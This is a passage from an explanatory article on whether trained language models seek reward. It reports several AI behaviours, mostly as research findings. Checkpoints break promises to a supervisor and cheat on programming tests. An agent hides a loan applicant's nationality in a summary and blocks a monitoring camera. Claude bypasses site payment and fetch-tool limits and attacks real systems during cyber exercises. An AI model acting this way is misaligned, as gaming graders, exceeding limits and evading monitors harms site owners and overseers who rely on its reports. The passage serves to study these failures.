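If the first copy uses double marks 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its users would have a negative gap.

The design needs two parties with opposed preferences because, when the researchers taught models only one party's preference in early trials, the models often assumed that the others shared it. A model that learns only that graders like double marks might use them because it thinks users like them too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since a model might not believe it or might recognise that it was being tested.

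They first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained each version to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the method failed to show that the user-pleasing version preferred users to the grader. The researchers think that version had not learned its role well, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

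The main experiment used four checkpoints, versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training, before any safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pairing of four parties (the fourth was a fictional European law) and three features of coding style. Over 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to any authority they read about. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but results on more realistic tasks were mixed.

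A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could complete its task only by using that tool. One set of documents described company leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other set swapped what the leaders want and what the grader rewards. The table shows how often the models broke their promise.

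| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour changed little after the documents about finishing the task. It changed much more when the model learned that the grader rewards honesty even though its developers supposedly no longer cared about honesty. The results were similar on a second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report.

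Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training by Redwood Research. On one coding feature, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for that of Kimi K2.5. Cheating alone doesn't show that a model cares about reward. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explains that a model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without ever considering the grader. But the invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general.

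These results are evidence against a strong reading of Turner's argument, that trained networks would not care about reward at all. They are consistent with his weaker point that reward doesn't have to become the target, since the early checkpoint responded much less to its beliefs about the grader. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

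The method also doesn't show whether these models value reward as an end. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or might seek it as a subgoal, such as to keep its developers from changing it. These two kinds of model should behave differently once graders can no longer affect anything the model cares about, but both produce a grader gap. Asking the model doesn't settle this either. In one test, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

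### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

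A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice attempts, and its odds of using a strategy double with every 100 attempts on which that strategy would work. At the start, the model is 100 times as likely to use a trick that works only on the current task as to work out what the grader wants. If all the attempts are at one task, both strategies get ten doublings, and the trick stays 100 times as likely. If the attempts are instead spread evenly over ten tasks, each with its own trick, each trick gets only one doubling. Working out what the grader wants still gets ten, which multiplies its odds by 1,024 and makes it about five times as likely as any one task's trick.

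The example assumes that the model gets to practise both strategies, however rarely it uses them at first. In real training, a model learns mainly from what it tries. If two strategies both succeed where others fail, and the model uses one of them nine times as often, that one gets nine times the reinforcement. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic and uses it to argue that what a model learns from reinforcement learning depends on what it learned before. Two models could then receive the same rewards and end up with different aims.

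In the model from an earlier analysis, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could begin with a very low probability and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability required multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor. These results come from simplified models. The increase that Højmark and colleagues found over o3's training is consistent with them, but their experiment compared different amounts of training and didn't test the effect of variety.

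### Do a language model's choices fit one utility function?

Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers and check whether the answers are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering*, with 500 written descriptions of outcomes. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders. They then fitted a model of choice in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

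probability of choosing A over B = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Suppose the square root is 1 for every pair. If a model chooses a peach over a pear 84 per cent of the time, the peach's utility is 1 higher than the pear's. If it also chooses the pear over an apple 84 per cent of the time, the peach's utility is 2 higher than the apple's, so the model should choose the peach over the apple about 98 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, the claim that it has a utility function fails.

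The fit was better for more capable models. Circular preferences, like the woman's for apple, pear and peach, became rare in the largest ones. These models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. OpenAI's GPT-4o discounted delayed rewards hyperbolically, like the man who stops for the berries.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value situations as means to ends. If a situation has a 70 per cent chance of leading to an outcome worth 10, and otherwise leads to one worth 0, its value as a means is 7. They compared the utilities that models gave to earlier situations with the utilities of the outcomes those situations tend to lead to, and the two matched better in larger models. This looks like a J derived from a U. But people also write approvingly of things that lead to good results, so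 a model could have learned both utilities from text without deriving one from the other.

The paper drew most attention for its "exchange rates". GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged this result in *Randomness, Not Representation*. The original questions had forced the model to choose between two outcomes, and when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o usually chose it. The original method also averages the model's choices over both orders of each pair. A model that always picks the first outcome therefore chooses each one 50 per cent of the time and is treated as indifferent between them, though it may have no attitude to the outcomes at all.

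Later in 2025, the blogger Arctotherium repeated the measurements on newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*. Most of them again valued groups of people unequally, but one of xAI's Grok models came close to valuing them equally. The replication also used forced choices, so it doesn't answer Khan and colleagues' objection.

Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, and that this worked better in larger models. This suggests that the network contains the information, but doesn't show that the network uses it to choose. When they gave the largest models open-ended decisions, the models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. Utilities fitted to answers about hypothetical outcomes therefore help predict what a model will choose, but they leave much of its behaviour unexplained.

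### Working past a restriction

AI agents, which use tools and websites to carry out tasks, provide evidence from outside such experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model, Claude, did things it should not have done on real websites. In some cases, Claude got around a token or payment requirement for accessing data, and in others it evaded the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

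Reaching the data was clearly a subgoal in these cases, but Claude's reason for pursuing it is less clear. Claude may have treated finishing the task as an end that outweighed the restriction, or it may have expected a grader to reward a finished task. It may also have valued respecting the restriction but misjudged whether it applied. We can't tell from the incidents which explanation is right, because getting the data would also have meant finishing the task and getting a good score.

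A separate Anthropic assessment of more serious incidents, in which Claude attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises, provides a little more evidence. The models only tried to solve the exercise they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop. They did not hide their actions. This looks more like a subgoal pursued too far than a hidden final aim, which would give an agent reason to depart from the exercise or conceal what it did.

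The models may have thought they were in a simulation. Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and had Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked, so a mistaken belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It behaved much like the helper who risks the eggs to fetch cocoa sooner.

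Changing the circumstances partway through the task could distinguish between the explanations. If the agent kept pursuing the data after someone cancelled the task, the data would no longer be just a means to that task. If the agent stopped trying to finish once it believed that nobody would score the result, finishing would have been a means to approval.

### Rewarding one step at a time

If developers can't easily find out what a network has come to pursue, they can instead limit which subgoals its training can reinforce. Ordinary reinforcement learning links each step to its later results. This is how the woman learns to fetch a ladder, but also how an agent can learn a long plan for getting reward in a way nobody intended.

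Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, proposed a method called MONA that removes this link. It rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. What actually happens later doesn't affect that step's reward. In the terms used here, the overseer's judgment takes the place of a learned J.

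Suppose the reward button in the shed is inside a locked box. Under ordinary training, an agent that once finds the key, opens the box and presses the button will learn to value the key. Under MONA, the reward for finding the key depends only on how good the overseer thinks that step is. Pressing the button could still earn a reward immediately, so MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step.

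The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three problems. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and got a reward if the program passed the tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, the model earned approval for the quality of its tests and gained nothing by making them easy to pass, and its programs improved.

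In the second problem, a model summarised a loan application and then used the summary to decide on it. The reward favoured decisions biased by nationality, but the summary was not supposed to mention nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary and use it when making the decision. Training with MONA did not teach the model to do this, because the summary's reward no longer depended on the decision that followed.

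The third was a simulated grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push in only one, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An ordinary learner blocked the camera with a box and pushed in more than one. Blocking the camera was a subgoal that earned no reward by itself, and the MONA agent never learned it.

The drawback is that the agent can't learn a good long plan from its success if the overseer doesn't understand why the plan is good. In the ladder example, eating the berries gives the woman a reward of 5 at once. She learns to fetch the ladder if the overseer correctly judges that step to be worth 8.1, but she learns to eat the berries if the overseer has never seen anyone use a ladder and gives the step an approval of 1. Even if she happens to fetch the ladder one day and eats the fruit, the 10 she gets for eating it doesn't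 reinforce the walk to the shed.
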